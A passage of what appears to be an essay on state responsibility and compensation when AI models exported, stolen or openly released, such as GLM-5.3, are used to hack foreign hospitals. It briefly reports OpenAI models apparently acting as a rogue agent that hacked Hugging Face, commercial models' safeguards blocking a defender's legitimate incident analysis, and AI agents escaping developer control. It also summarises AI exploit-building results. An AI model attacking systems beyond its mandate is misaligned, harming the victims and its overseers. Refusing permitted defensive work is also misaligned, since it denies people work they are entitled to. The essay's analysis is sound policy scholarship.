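The evidence about Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is more damaging. Israel's defence ministry must approve each export. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the ministry had declined to renew a licence for Saudi Arabia because of abuses, and that the system began to fail without NSO's maintenance. According to the newspaper, the Saudi crown prince then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, whose office had the ministry restore the service. Netanyahu has denied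 offering such systems to foreign leaders in return for political favours. If the report is right, Israel knew of the abuses, could stop the service and chose to resume it. That still doesn't prove Israel was virtually certain of further abuse, but a claim of ignorance would be much harder to believe from Israel than from the states in CCDCOE's example.

### AI exports

The American export programme does more than permit sales. An executive order of July 2025 invited companies to propose packages of chips, data services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and directed agencies to support them with loans and guarantees. A guarantee is the government's own aid, so if one helped to finance a sale to B, C would not have to show that the company's conduct counted as the government's. The packages must comply with American export controls and policies on end users, which gives officials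 a reason to ask who the customer is. A package for schools and tax offices is like the jeeps, and would not make the United States complicit in whatever else the buyer's government did. A hacking model for an intelligence agency with a record of attacking hospitals would be closer to the refuelling stop.

China has promised developing countries help with AI, and its companies have sold cameras and face-recognition systems to many governments, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Police can use these systems to find a murderer or a dissident. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped Ugandan officials get into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it. The newspaper found no evidence that China's government or Huawei's executives in China had known. On those facts, the technicians may have been complicit,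 but China was not. China would be complicit if the story led its officials to expect more spying of this kind and a state bank then paid to expand the system.

Foreign armed forces also use ordinary commercial services. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The case suggests that a supplier can act after a sale but may see little beforehand, since Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists.

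The company, not the American government, cut off the service. If a government requires no licence for such a sale and gives no other help, it has arguably done nothing that counts as aid under article 16, because the traditional view excludes omissions. A government that licenses AI exports carefully could therefore face more legal risk than one that lets its companies sell to anyone. Against a government that requires no licence, C would have to rely on due diligence, which covers omissions.

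### "The buyer is a sovereign state"

An exporting government may say that B's government decides what B does, and that it would be arrogant for A to supervise it. This is partly right. A has no right to read another government's messages just because they pass through its servers, and B may refuse a contract that lets A monitor its security services. Agreeing not to look doesn't automatically make A wilfully blind, because wilful blindness requires that credible evidence exists and that A avoids it.

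But B's sovereignty gives it no right to A's model. Refusing a sale does not interfere in B's government, any more than a bank governs a customer by refusing him a loan. Article 16 treats B as a sovereign state with the main responsibility for its own acts, and covers only the help A gave. A can also choose less intrusive conditions, such as a ban on offensive hacking or the right to suspend access if an independent body finds evidence of abuse. If B rejects even those, that is some evidence of how it intends to use the model. If A wants to promise confidentiality, it should check B before the sale, because it will be able to see less afterwards.

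### "Better us than a worse supplier"

Governments also defend exports as a way of winning allies. They argue that if A does not sell to B, a rival will, and the rival may supply a model with fewer safeguards without asking how B will use it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, accept that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. For example, an aid agency might have to supply a warlord so that the people he controls do not starve. But they insist that the contribution is still wrong in itself, even if the intentions are pure.

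By that standard, A's defence depends on who benefits. If selling a safeguarded model to B prevented worse attacks on C's hospitals, A could justify the sale to the patients. If the sale mainly brought A a military base or a vote at the United Nations, A would be gaining an advantage for its own people by risking strangers' lives. Article 16 contains no exception for winning allies. Under its commentary, A may owe no compensation for an attack that would clearly have happened anyway, but its help could still be unlawful.

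Alliances also make a supplier less willing to use its control. If the report about Pegasus is right, officials had a good reason to keep the Saudi system switched off, but the government put its relationship with Saudi Arabia first. A government that exports AI to gain influence should expect to face the same choice, and should decide before the sale what would make it cut off supply.

The defence also weakens if A's exports succeed in making B an ally that depends on A's models, updates and servers. A would then have more power to stop an attack than it had before, and less excuse for letting one go ahead. The Court expected Serbia to try to restrain the Bosnian Serbs because Serbia had close ties to them.

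## Open release: harm by users nobody chose

When a developer in A posts a model's weights online, nobody in A chooses who downloads them. B is one of perhaps a million people who do, most of whom want to write software or study the model. A has no contract with B and can't cut off B's access by shutting down servers. If B then uses the model to attack C's hospitals, A's government can truthfully say that it didn't know of B.

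State A could hardly say that it had expected no attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a million downloaders has only a one-in-100,000 chance of trying to attack a hospital with the model. A should then expect about ten attempts. A government that has seen tests showing that the model hacks well cannot count on every attempt failing.

### Knowing that someone will do it

Suppose a man makes 50,000 copies of a hotel's master key and hands them out at a football ground with the hotel's address attached. He doesn't know which fan will rob the guests, and almost every fan is honest. The guests could still rightly blame him, and not knowing the thief would not excuse him.

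English criminal law accepts a similar idea. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting crime if he believes his act will help someone commit one or more of several offences, even if he has no belief about which. He has a defence if he acted reasonably.

Some defence of this kind is needed, because otherwise suppliers would be at fault whenever they were nearly certain that someone in a large group would misuse their product. A carmaker knows that robbers will use some of its cars to get away from banks, and a publisher of chemistry textbooks knows that a few readers will be poisoners, but neither is at fault for that alone. The carmaker's customers benefit enormously, and a robber gains little from having one make of car rather than another. The man with the keys, by contrast, provided nothing useful to honest fans but gave thieves what they lacked.

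Knowing which individual is dangerous also lets a supplier take precautions that burden innocent people less. An exporter that learns that one customer is planning an attack can refuse that customer and serve everyone else. A developer that expects ten attackers among a million downloaders can stop them only by withholding the weights from the other 999,990 as well. Near-certainty that some members of a group will cause harm can show that A foresaw it, even if A didn't know which members they would be. But A has a better argument for going ahead than an exporter who knew about B, because refusing would have burdened innocent people more.

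The rules on complicity fit this case poorly. Many of the most likely attackers are gangs, which article 16 does not cover. Even if B is a government, it may not have thought of attacking anyone when the developer published the model. A's help would then have ended before A could know of any plan, as in the Srebrenica case. C would have to rely on due diligence, which does not require A to have known about B.

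Nobody can recall the weights after an open release, so the timing of the decision matters more than it does for an export. When the evidence is poor and likely to improve soon, a developer has reason to wait, because it can still publish after the new evidence arrives. The drawback is that defenders may need the model in the meantime.

### The release of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, faced this choice in August 2026. It had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June, and it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the new model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai said that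 the model's hacking ability had advanced faster than it expected, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports, but it had trained the model to improve at this.

Z.ai held the weights back at first and gave access to selected security partners. In a statement quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), it said the model could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks". A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the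 model to reject malicious tasks. But someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

The weights went online two weeks after the announcement. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out, Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may have been enough for a security company to learn what GLM-5.3 could do, but it gave hospitals very little time to prepare. Two months had not been enough for many English hospitals to protect themselves from WannaCry.

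Outside researchers published their main findings after the release. On 17 September, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models it had evaluated, and about four months behind the leading American models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their results on 29 September. In one of their tests, which EconoTimes summarises, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, and that the model could also help defenders. Anthropic sells a rival product, but its findings on the model's capability agree with those of CAISI, which does not.

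In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work. The researchers set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including the cost of preparing the experiment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

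These results all came after Z.ai had published the weights, so they could not affect that decision. The company and its partners had tested the model before release, but a government that wanted an independent opinion needed it in the last two weeks of August.

EconoTimes reports that China's commerce and science ministries opened a consultation on export controls for this kind of technology on 16 October, with comments due by 15 November. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict the export of AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure. After that statement, China could not easily claim that it had not foreseen the danger. The draft does not name GLM-5.3.

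According to the ministry, the controls would cover restricted technology sent abroad to run on local machines, but not remote use through a website or other interface. Exempting remote use makes sense because a provider can cut off a remote user. But the controls would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. That is understandable for GLM-5.3, which is already out. But unless the final rules treat publishing as an export, a company that needs permission to send a future model to one foreign customer could release it to everyone without permission.

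### How much harm has open release done?

Some of the clearest evidence of harm abroad concerns models less capable than GLM-5.3. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. The groups had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models, and other open models, according to *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026), a Bloomberg article published by Deccan Chronicle.

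An increase in recorded attacks after the groups adopted AI does not prove that AI caused it. Their governments may have given them more staff or more targets at the same time, and investigators may have become better at detecting attacks. A count of attacks is also a poor measure of damage, since a hundred failed break-ins may hurt nobody while a single successful one closes a hospital. TeamT5 said it could not always tell which model the hackers had used, but that they generally liked DeepSeek because it performed well and they could customise it.

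The finding is also a poor test of what open release adds. Hackers who work for the Chinese state might have been able to get a Chinese company's model even if the company had kept the weights private. And if a government directs the groups, it is directly responsible for their attacks, regardless of what it did about the model. Better evidence would come from cases involving criminals or foreign governments that could not have obtained a comparable model another way.

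Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has made the best-known case that the danger is tolerable. In April, the newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* accepted that the risk to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier fears about open models. A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He therefore thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that hacking incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing problem rather than a sudden jump in risk.

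Soon afterwards, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies work with software. Lambert added that a flaw is only one step towards harm. Epoch's attack on Firefox, for example, would have required someone to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

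That last point is right, and it is a good reason not to treat every impressive test result as a disaster. But one quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because gangs need time to learn a new tool and victims often take months to discover or report a break-in. Black October is not strong evidence of harm either, because many of the disclosures came from people repairing software. The world as a whole may also be "fine" if most companies patch their systems, even while patients die in a few poor hospitals that do not.

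Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait to see how bad criminal hacking gets before acting, whereas a takeover by a superintelligent AI might give no warning. This is a reasonable policy if the losses are mostly money and governments learn from them quickly. It is harder to defend to the people who suffer the losses that others learn from, particularly if they live abroad and have no say in when governments act. What a government learns can also protect them only from later models, because the current one has already been released.

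Defenders have also gained from open release. The clearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models. The attackers reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

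Closed American models carried out the attack, and an open Chinese model helped to clear it up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites the incident as a reason not to treat American and Chinese AI as a zero-sum contest. The case for open weights would be weaker if commercial providers could quickly verify defenders and lift the restrictions for them. Running GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, also took a company with strong engineers and a lot of computing power, and most hospitals have neither.

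### "Foreigners gain too"

A government that lets its companies publish models can say it is giving foreigners something valuable. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both the same class of tools, which a few rich organisations would otherwise control. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions on the most capable hacking models excessive and likely to damage security in the long run. Guillermo Rauch, whose company Vercel hosts websites, also expected defenders to benefit from GLM-5.3's low cost.

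Suppose all this is true and C is better off on average. C has 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 5% chance of a serious attack this year, so C should expect 50 attacks. After the release, 900 hospitals with good engineers use the model to repair their systems, and their risk falls to 2%. The other 100 have nobody who can do the repairs, and their risk rises to 15% because attackers now have the model too. C should now expect 33 attacks, 18 on the first group and 15 on the second.

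A can justify the release to patients in the 900 hospitals. It cannot tell patients in the other 100 that it acted for their benefit, because it tripled their risk. They never agreed to bear that risk to make others safer, and most did not know about the model. People usually reject such a trade between individuals. A doctor may give a patient a drug that is more likely to help than to harm her, but may not harm her to help the patient in the next bed.

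If nobody could predict which hospitals would end up in the smaller group, each patient's overall risk would fall from 5% to 3.3%, and a patient who cared about her own safety would have reason to accept the release. But governments can usually guess which hospitals will be worse off, because those that cannot repair their software are mostly those already short of money and staff. A can do better by helping these hospitals before the release. If their risk also falls to 5% or below, the release makes no group worse off. A month of repairs would cost far less than training the model, and a government that cites benefits to foreigners should be willing to spend something to help those who would not benefit.

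### "Publishing is speech"

A developer may also say that posting weights is publishing, and that a free country does not stop people publishing because some readers might do harm. This defence has some legal support. In 2001, in a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, an American appeals court held that computer code is a form of speech. But the court upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it expressed.

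The philosopher T. M. Scanlon drew a similar line in 1972. He thought a government may not silence a speaker merely because listeners might be persuaded to do wrong. A person who acts on an argument has judged it for himself, so the responsibility is his. But Scanlon imagined an inventor who finds an easy way to make nerve gas at home, and thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe. The inventor gives people who already want to kill the means to do it, rather than persuading them to kill.

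Weights are more like a recipe than an argument, since an attacker downloads them to run the model and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and a general ban on publishing them would damage that research. A rule covering only models that score above a set level on hacking tests, or a delay of some months, would restrict much less. The developer could still publish papers describing the model.

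Freedom of speech is also mainly a right that the developer holds against its own government, whereas A's government needs a defence it can use against C. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the sharing of information across borders, but allows legal restrictions that are necessary to protect other people's rights, public order or national security. Even if A's constitution forbade any restriction, the rules on state responsibility would not let A cite it to justify breaking an international obligation.

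### "The licence forbids it"

Some open-weight models come with licences that forbid illegal or harmful uses. These terms have some value against companies that host the model or build it into a product. Such a company has something to lose, the developer can find and sue it, and its lawyers will probably read the licence first. But a licence will not deter a gang that is willing to hold hospital records to ransom, and the developer would have to find the gang's members before it could sue them.

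GLM-5.2 lacked even that protection. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The licence also excludes the developer's liability for damage, but the patients in C never accepted it and lose no rights under it.

A ban on misuse can count against a developer. A clause forbidding attacks on hospitals shows that someone considered such attacks before the release. If the developer took no other precaution, the clause suggests that it foresaw the harm and did little to prevent it. The licence would not help A's government much either, because a due diligence claim concerns the measures A took, and a private contract that nobody can enforce against B is a very weak measure.

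### Permitting a release and promoting it

A government may have no rule against publishing open models, or it may want as many people as possible to use them, as the American AI Action Plan partly does, because their spread brings influence and customers. In China, researchers told Shen (2026) in July that the government was weighing the security risks of open-weight models against an innovation strategy that had been crucial to its race with the United States. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing the gap between the two countries.

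The Hugging Face incident shows how open release can serve national prestige. The state-run Global Times presented GLM-5.2's part in it as a success for China, in an article where Chinese experts say the episode demonstrates the value of their country's vision of open, shared AI (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). A government that takes credit for the good results foreigners get from a model has a weak case for calling the model a purely private matter when the results are bad.

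But a government does not cause a release by taking credit for it afterwards. Z.ai may have published its weights to win customers, and might have done so whatever officials in Beijing thought. To show that promotion made a difference, C would need evidence that grants, contracts or official pressure led companies to publish models they would otherwise have kept private or published later. Even then, promotion would usually not amount to the control needed to treat a company's release as the state's own act.

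Where promotion does have that effect, it makes the state more responsible in two ways. First, the state has acted, so it can no longer say that it merely failed to stop somebody else. Second, it has chosen a policy whose success depends on wide use. Each new country that adopts the model adds to the state's influence and probably to the number of people who might misuse it, so the state cannot plan for the influence and treat the misuse as unforeseeable. If the state promotes release to get ahead of a rival, it is also putting foreigners at risk to gain an advantage for its own citizens, and its duty to those citizens does little to excuse that.

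A state that only permits releases can be more at fault than one that promotes them. Suppose a government funds open models but tests each for hacking ability and delays the dangerous ones until foreign hospitals have had time to prepare. That government is less at fault than one that spends nothing on open models, reads a report that a company's next model can disable hospital networks, and lets the company publish it the same week.

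China's position in late 2026 is mixed. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. The October proposal moves in that direction for hacking tools, but it exempts published technology, which protects the part of the industry that China's innovation strategy depends on.

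## How much of the harm the state answers for

Even if A was careless, its government may argue that most of the blame belongs to B, leaving little for A. Blomberg's objection to the "pie model" answers that argument, since blame is not a fixed sum. Compensation, however, does have to be divided. If the attack costs C's hospitals $10 million, they may collect no more than that, so every dollar B pays is one that A doesn't have to.

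### What B owes A

Bazargan-Forward argues that B's free choice makes B's own conduct worse, because B wrongs A as well as the patients. He calls this the principle of wrongfully imposed accountability. By "accountable" he means liable to bear burdens so that others can prevent a harm or compensate its victims. Most philosophers ask instead whether B's free choice makes A's conduct less bad.

The principle gives A a claim that B not attack, based on three premises. First, the attack makes A accountable. A was already careless, but it owed the patients no compensation until B harmed them. Second, B can avoid making A accountable by not attacking. B is already obliged not to attack, so A's claim takes away nothing B was entitled to. Third, B uses A's work for a wrongful end that A rejects. This premise keeps the claim narrow, since nobody has a general right not to be made liable by what others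 do.

The state that developed the AI can complain that the attackers made it a contributor to the deaths, but the attackers cannot complain that the state made them attack, because it only gave them the opportunity.

Bazargan-Forward concludes that B is usually liable to bear more than A. Suppose the only way to prevent a harm is to break B's wrist, but the harm to the victims is slightly too small to justify that. Preventing it would also spare A from becoming accountable, and this good may be enough to justify breaking B's wrist. But A can still be liable to bear more than B if A had worse intentions or took a much larger risk, or if B has an excuse.

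B's additional wrong is against A, so the natural remedy is for B to reimburse A for whatever A pays the patients. The argument does not justify A paying the patients less.

A case called Firearm Dump tests the principle. A reckless and lazy man wants to get rid of his guns, so he throws them out of his car window as he drives through a high-crime part of town. He doesn't want anyone to use them, but a criminal uses one to commit a murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer wronged the man who threw the gun away, strange as that sounds, but that the man has no standing to complain. The man showed so little concern for other people's safety that any complaint from him would be hypocritical.

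A state that guarded its model well and lost it anyway is nothing like this man and can complain freely to B. One that skipped a protection to save time is closer to the worker who left his keys in the bulldozer. He was careless, but he can still resent the vandal. A is more like the man if it read tests showing that a model could disable hospital networks and let a company publish it the same week. Even then the cases differ, because the man's conduct was pointless and a release benefits honest users.

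A different problem arises when A exports a model to a customer, B, that has a record of attacking hospitals. If A did not care what B did with the model, it is doubtful that A rejected B's purpose. The last premise then fails, and B may not have wronged A.

### Three rules for dividing the loss

Under a cut-off rule, which applies the voluntary intervention principle to compensation, the state that developed the AI owes nothing once the attacker has freely chosen to attack. Under a share rule, the state and the attacker each pay a part that reflects their fault and their contribution to the harm. Under a whole-loss rule, the victim may collect full compensation from the state, which may then try to recover the attacker's part from the attacker.

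The share rule and the whole-loss rule have the same result if B pays what it owes, but criminal gangs seldom do. Under the share rule, the patients then go without the missing money, whereas under the whole-loss rule A has to pay it. The best argument for the whole-loss rule is that A did something wrong and the patients did not. The best argument against it is that a state with a small part in the harm could end up paying for nearly all of it because it was the only party with money.

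International law is closest to the whole-loss rule. Under article 31 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act causes, including suffering as well as financial loss. Reparation should, as far as possible, restore the situation that would probably have existed without the wrongful act. The injury must not be too remote. Tribunals have judged remoteness by how direct or foreseeable the injury was, or by whether the broken rule was meant to prevent it. C also cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, so hospitals that ignored an available repair for months after the first attacks might lose part of their claim.

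A state does not normally owe less because another wrongdoer was involved. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ awarded Britain the full amount of its claim against Albania, although somebody else, apparently Yugoslavia, had laid the mines. According to the commission's commentary, the argument for full reparation is even stronger when the other wrongdoer is a private person, because the victims then have no second state to pursue.

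Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as when two governments run an operation together. The injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may be able to seek a contribution from the others. Nauru, for example, sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered with Britain and New Zealand. Australia agreed to pay an amount corresponding to the whole claim, and the other two later contributed.

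A and B will usually have committed different wrongs, since A failed to guard a model and B attacked hospitals. Corfu Channel is a better guide to that case than Article 47, which does not settle it. The commentary to Article 47 does not recognise any general rule that each wrongdoer is liable for all of the harm.

A court would first have to find that A broke an obligation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life obliges a state to address threats from AI developed on its territory, even if the people in danger live abroad. How much A then owes may depend on which duty it broke, as the ICJ's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) shows. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sought reparation from Uganda for the war of 1998 to 2003. As the occupier of the district of Ituri, Uganda had a duty to prevent abuses there, even by rebels acting independently. It failed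 to do so, and therefore owed reparation for what the rebels did there, except for any injury it could prove its failure had not caused.

Elsewhere in the country, Uganda owed nothing for groups that it neither controlled nor had a duty to police. Where Uganda had supported a rebel group, the ICJ asked whether that support was a "sufficiently direct and certain cause" of each injury. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* notes that the Court declined to set Uganda's liability in proportion to its supposed "influence", or to excuse Uganda on the ground that the damage also had other causes.

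C would want a court to treat A as it treated Uganda in Ituri. That comparison is strongest if B attacks through servers in A, because A controls its own territory at least as fully as an occupier controls a foreign district. If B runs a copy of the AI at home, a court is more likely to require C to prove that A's carelessness was a direct and certain cause of the deaths.

Victims may also receive far less than they claim. Congo demanded $11 billion from Uganda, according to the BBC's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325m for DR Congo occupation*. The Court awarded about 3% of that, in five annual instalments that it considered within Uganda's capacity to pay.

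### The rules applied to $1.2 billion

In the invented example, B did $2.4 billion of harm in C. Half of it was A's marginal harm, counting the effect of A's racing on its rival. The other half would have happened anyway, and only B owes compensation for it. The table applies the three rules to A's half and assumes A was at fault in each variant.

| Variant | Assumed share | Cut-off rule | Share rule | Whole-loss rule, before any recovery from B |
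|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20% | $0 | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| Open release | 35% | $0 | $420 million | $1.2 billion |
| Export | 50% | $0 | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

The order of the shares is easier to defend than their sizes. The share for theft assumes that A skipped an available protection to save time. It is the lowest because A was at least trying to keep B out. In the open release, A had seen tests showing that the model could attack hospitals, and it let the developer publish the model before hospitals could prepare. A had good reason to expect an attack, but it did not choose B, and honest users gained from the release. In the export, A sold to B despite a credible warning and could have cut off access when the attacks began. If A was virtually certain of the attack, it could also be complicit under article 16.

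If B stole the model, it owes $960 million of A's half under the share rule. If B pays only a quarter of that, $240 million, and A pays its own $240 million, C receives $480 million and is left $720 million short. Under the whole-loss rule, A pays C the full $1.2 billion, recovers $240 million from B and bears the other $960 million, four times its share.

A is most likely to recover money from B after an export, because it knows who B is and can make reimbursement a condition of the sale. After an open release, A may never learn who B is.

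A court might start from a smaller sum. No general rule of international law forbids racing, so A's only wrongful act might be its failure to guard the model. Reparation would then aim to restore the situation in which A still raced but guarded the model. The marginal harm would therefore be the lower figure of $800 million, and 20% of that is $160 million.

If A took every reasonable precaution against theft, it owes nothing under any of the three rules, because each applies only if A was at fault. The patients would then have to seek compensation from B, or from A under a rule that makes it pay without fault.

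### Liability without fault

States have accepted such a rule for objects in space. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object does on the ground, so victims need not show that anyone was careless. "Launching state" includes a state that procures a launch and one from whose territory an object takes off, so a government can be liable for a private company's rocket without any need to attribute the company's conduct to the state. If the space objects of two states collide and the wreckage hits a third state, the third may collect its whole loss from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if their shares of fault cannot be established.

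A launching state can reduce its liability by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause damage, but the convention lists no such exception for sabotage by an outsider. If the same rule applied to AI, A would have to pay for an attack that used its model even if it had guarded the model perfectly. According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, states have invoked the convention only once, after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

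Lawyers disagree about whether advanced AI belongs with activities of this kind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares AI agents that escape their developers' control with chemicals that leak into rivers or the air. British law can impose liability for such leaks without fault. The paper considers similar criminal offences for AI developers, though it accepts that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe. The comparison fits an AI that escapes by itself better than one that B misuses.

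*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is very dangerous but in well-known ways, so its users can take precautions. This difference could be a reason to excuse AI developers, who may not know what to guard against, but it also makes fault harder to prove. If nobody can say which precaution would have worked, the patients cannot show that A omitted it, so they get no compensation under a rule based on fault.

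Control is another difficulty. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that strict liability, or liability without fault, rests on the idea that someone has created a danger and can control it. This rationale fits a model on A's own servers better than a stolen or openly released copy. But excusing A after an open release would be perverse, because a state could then avoid liability by giving up its means of preventing harm.

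The law on nuclear power goes further on theft and sabotage. Tran (2026) reports in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that no convention on civil nuclear liability excuses a reactor's operator on the ground that a deliberate attack caused the damage. The operator remains responsible for keeping attackers out. When states were drafting one of these conventions, Germany and Austria objected that putting all the liability on the operator could let other negligent parties escape it.

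The main argument against strict liability is that AI is too widely useful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a platform technology, on which nearly all other economic and scientific activity will depend. American law broadly protects providers of such technologies from liability for misuse, and the paper warns that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably become strict in practice. An electricity company should not have to pay whenever a burglar uses a power drill. But the comparison is much weaker for a model that its developer has trained to find software flaws and that tests show can break into hospital computer systems. C also never agreed to America's choice about who should bear the losses from misuse.

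Frontier AI is therefore too varied for a single rule. The case for liability without fault is good for models that score above a set level on hacking tests, because they could do very great harm to people who had no say in the risk. Under such a rule, A would owe more than most people seem to think blame requires, since participants in the compensation experiments expected little from someone who innocently enabled an injury. The rule is justified because a state that chooses to run an exceptional risk should pay for the harm that results.

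### Warning, helping and containing

A must meet some of its obligations before a court apportions liability. Accountability in Bazargan-Forward's sense includes bearing the burden of preventing harm. He thinks that if someone had to suffer a serious but non-lethal injury to stop the murder in Firearm Dump, it would be permissible to impose a much greater injury on the man who threw away the guns than on a bystander. By the same reasoning, if A was careless, it should bear more of the burden of stopping an attack in progress than countries that had nothing to do with the model.

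The commission's articles also require a state to end a continuing wrongful act and, if circumstances require, to give assurances that it will not happen again. A may have to cut off B's access if it exported the AI to B. If the AI was stolen, A should close the gap the thief used, and C could reasonably ask for proof that it has done so.

Space law contains a more demanding model. Under the Space Liability Convention, when a space object endangers many lives, states must consider giving rapid help if the victim state asks. An earlier agreement on the rescue of astronauts and the return of space objects imposes a stronger duty. A country that finds a hazardous object on its territory may notify the launching authority, which must "immediately take effective steps" to remove the danger, under that country's direction. Under an equivalent duty for AI, A's engineers would have to work in C's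 hospitals, on C's instructions, until they had repaired the flaws that B was exploiting.

B's greater guilt does not reduce these duties. If only A knows which flaws its model tends to find, nobody else can supply 80% of the warning. Helping C would also reduce what A owes. If the attacks cause $100 million of harm a month, help that ended them three months early would cut A's marginal harm from $1.2 billion to $900 million.

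### Does A owe more because it gained?

A's companies may earn billions from the race, and its armed forces may become stronger, but these gains came from developing AI and not from B's attack. This makes A different from someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting. People sometimes owe something just because they gained, and the buyer should give the painting back despite having done nothing wrong.

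A quarry is a closer comparison. The owner blasts rock with every reasonable precaution, but a stone flies over the fence and breaks a neighbour's roof. The owner gained nothing from the broken roof but did profit from the blasting, which brought the neighbour only risk, so it seems fair that the quarry should pay for the repair.

However, a state's gain from the race is a poor measure of how much it should pay. Suppose two states race equally carefully, and thieves steal a model from each and cause the same harm with it. One state's companies earn $10 billion and the other's go bankrupt. If gain alone decided what they owed, the second state would owe nothing. Foreign customers who got cheaper software because of the race would also owe something. If A was at fault, it already owes C compensation for the loss, so an extra payment for A's gains would give C more than it lost.

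A's gain matters most when A was not at fault and B cannot pay. Somebody then has to bear the loss, and A, unlike the patients, has benefited from the risk. Tran finds some support for a similar view about public money. Few scholars want governments to fully underwrite compensation for AI harm, because companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. The exception is a government that is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A state that funds a race to gain power over its rivals fits that description well.

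### Compensation schemes and what stands in their way

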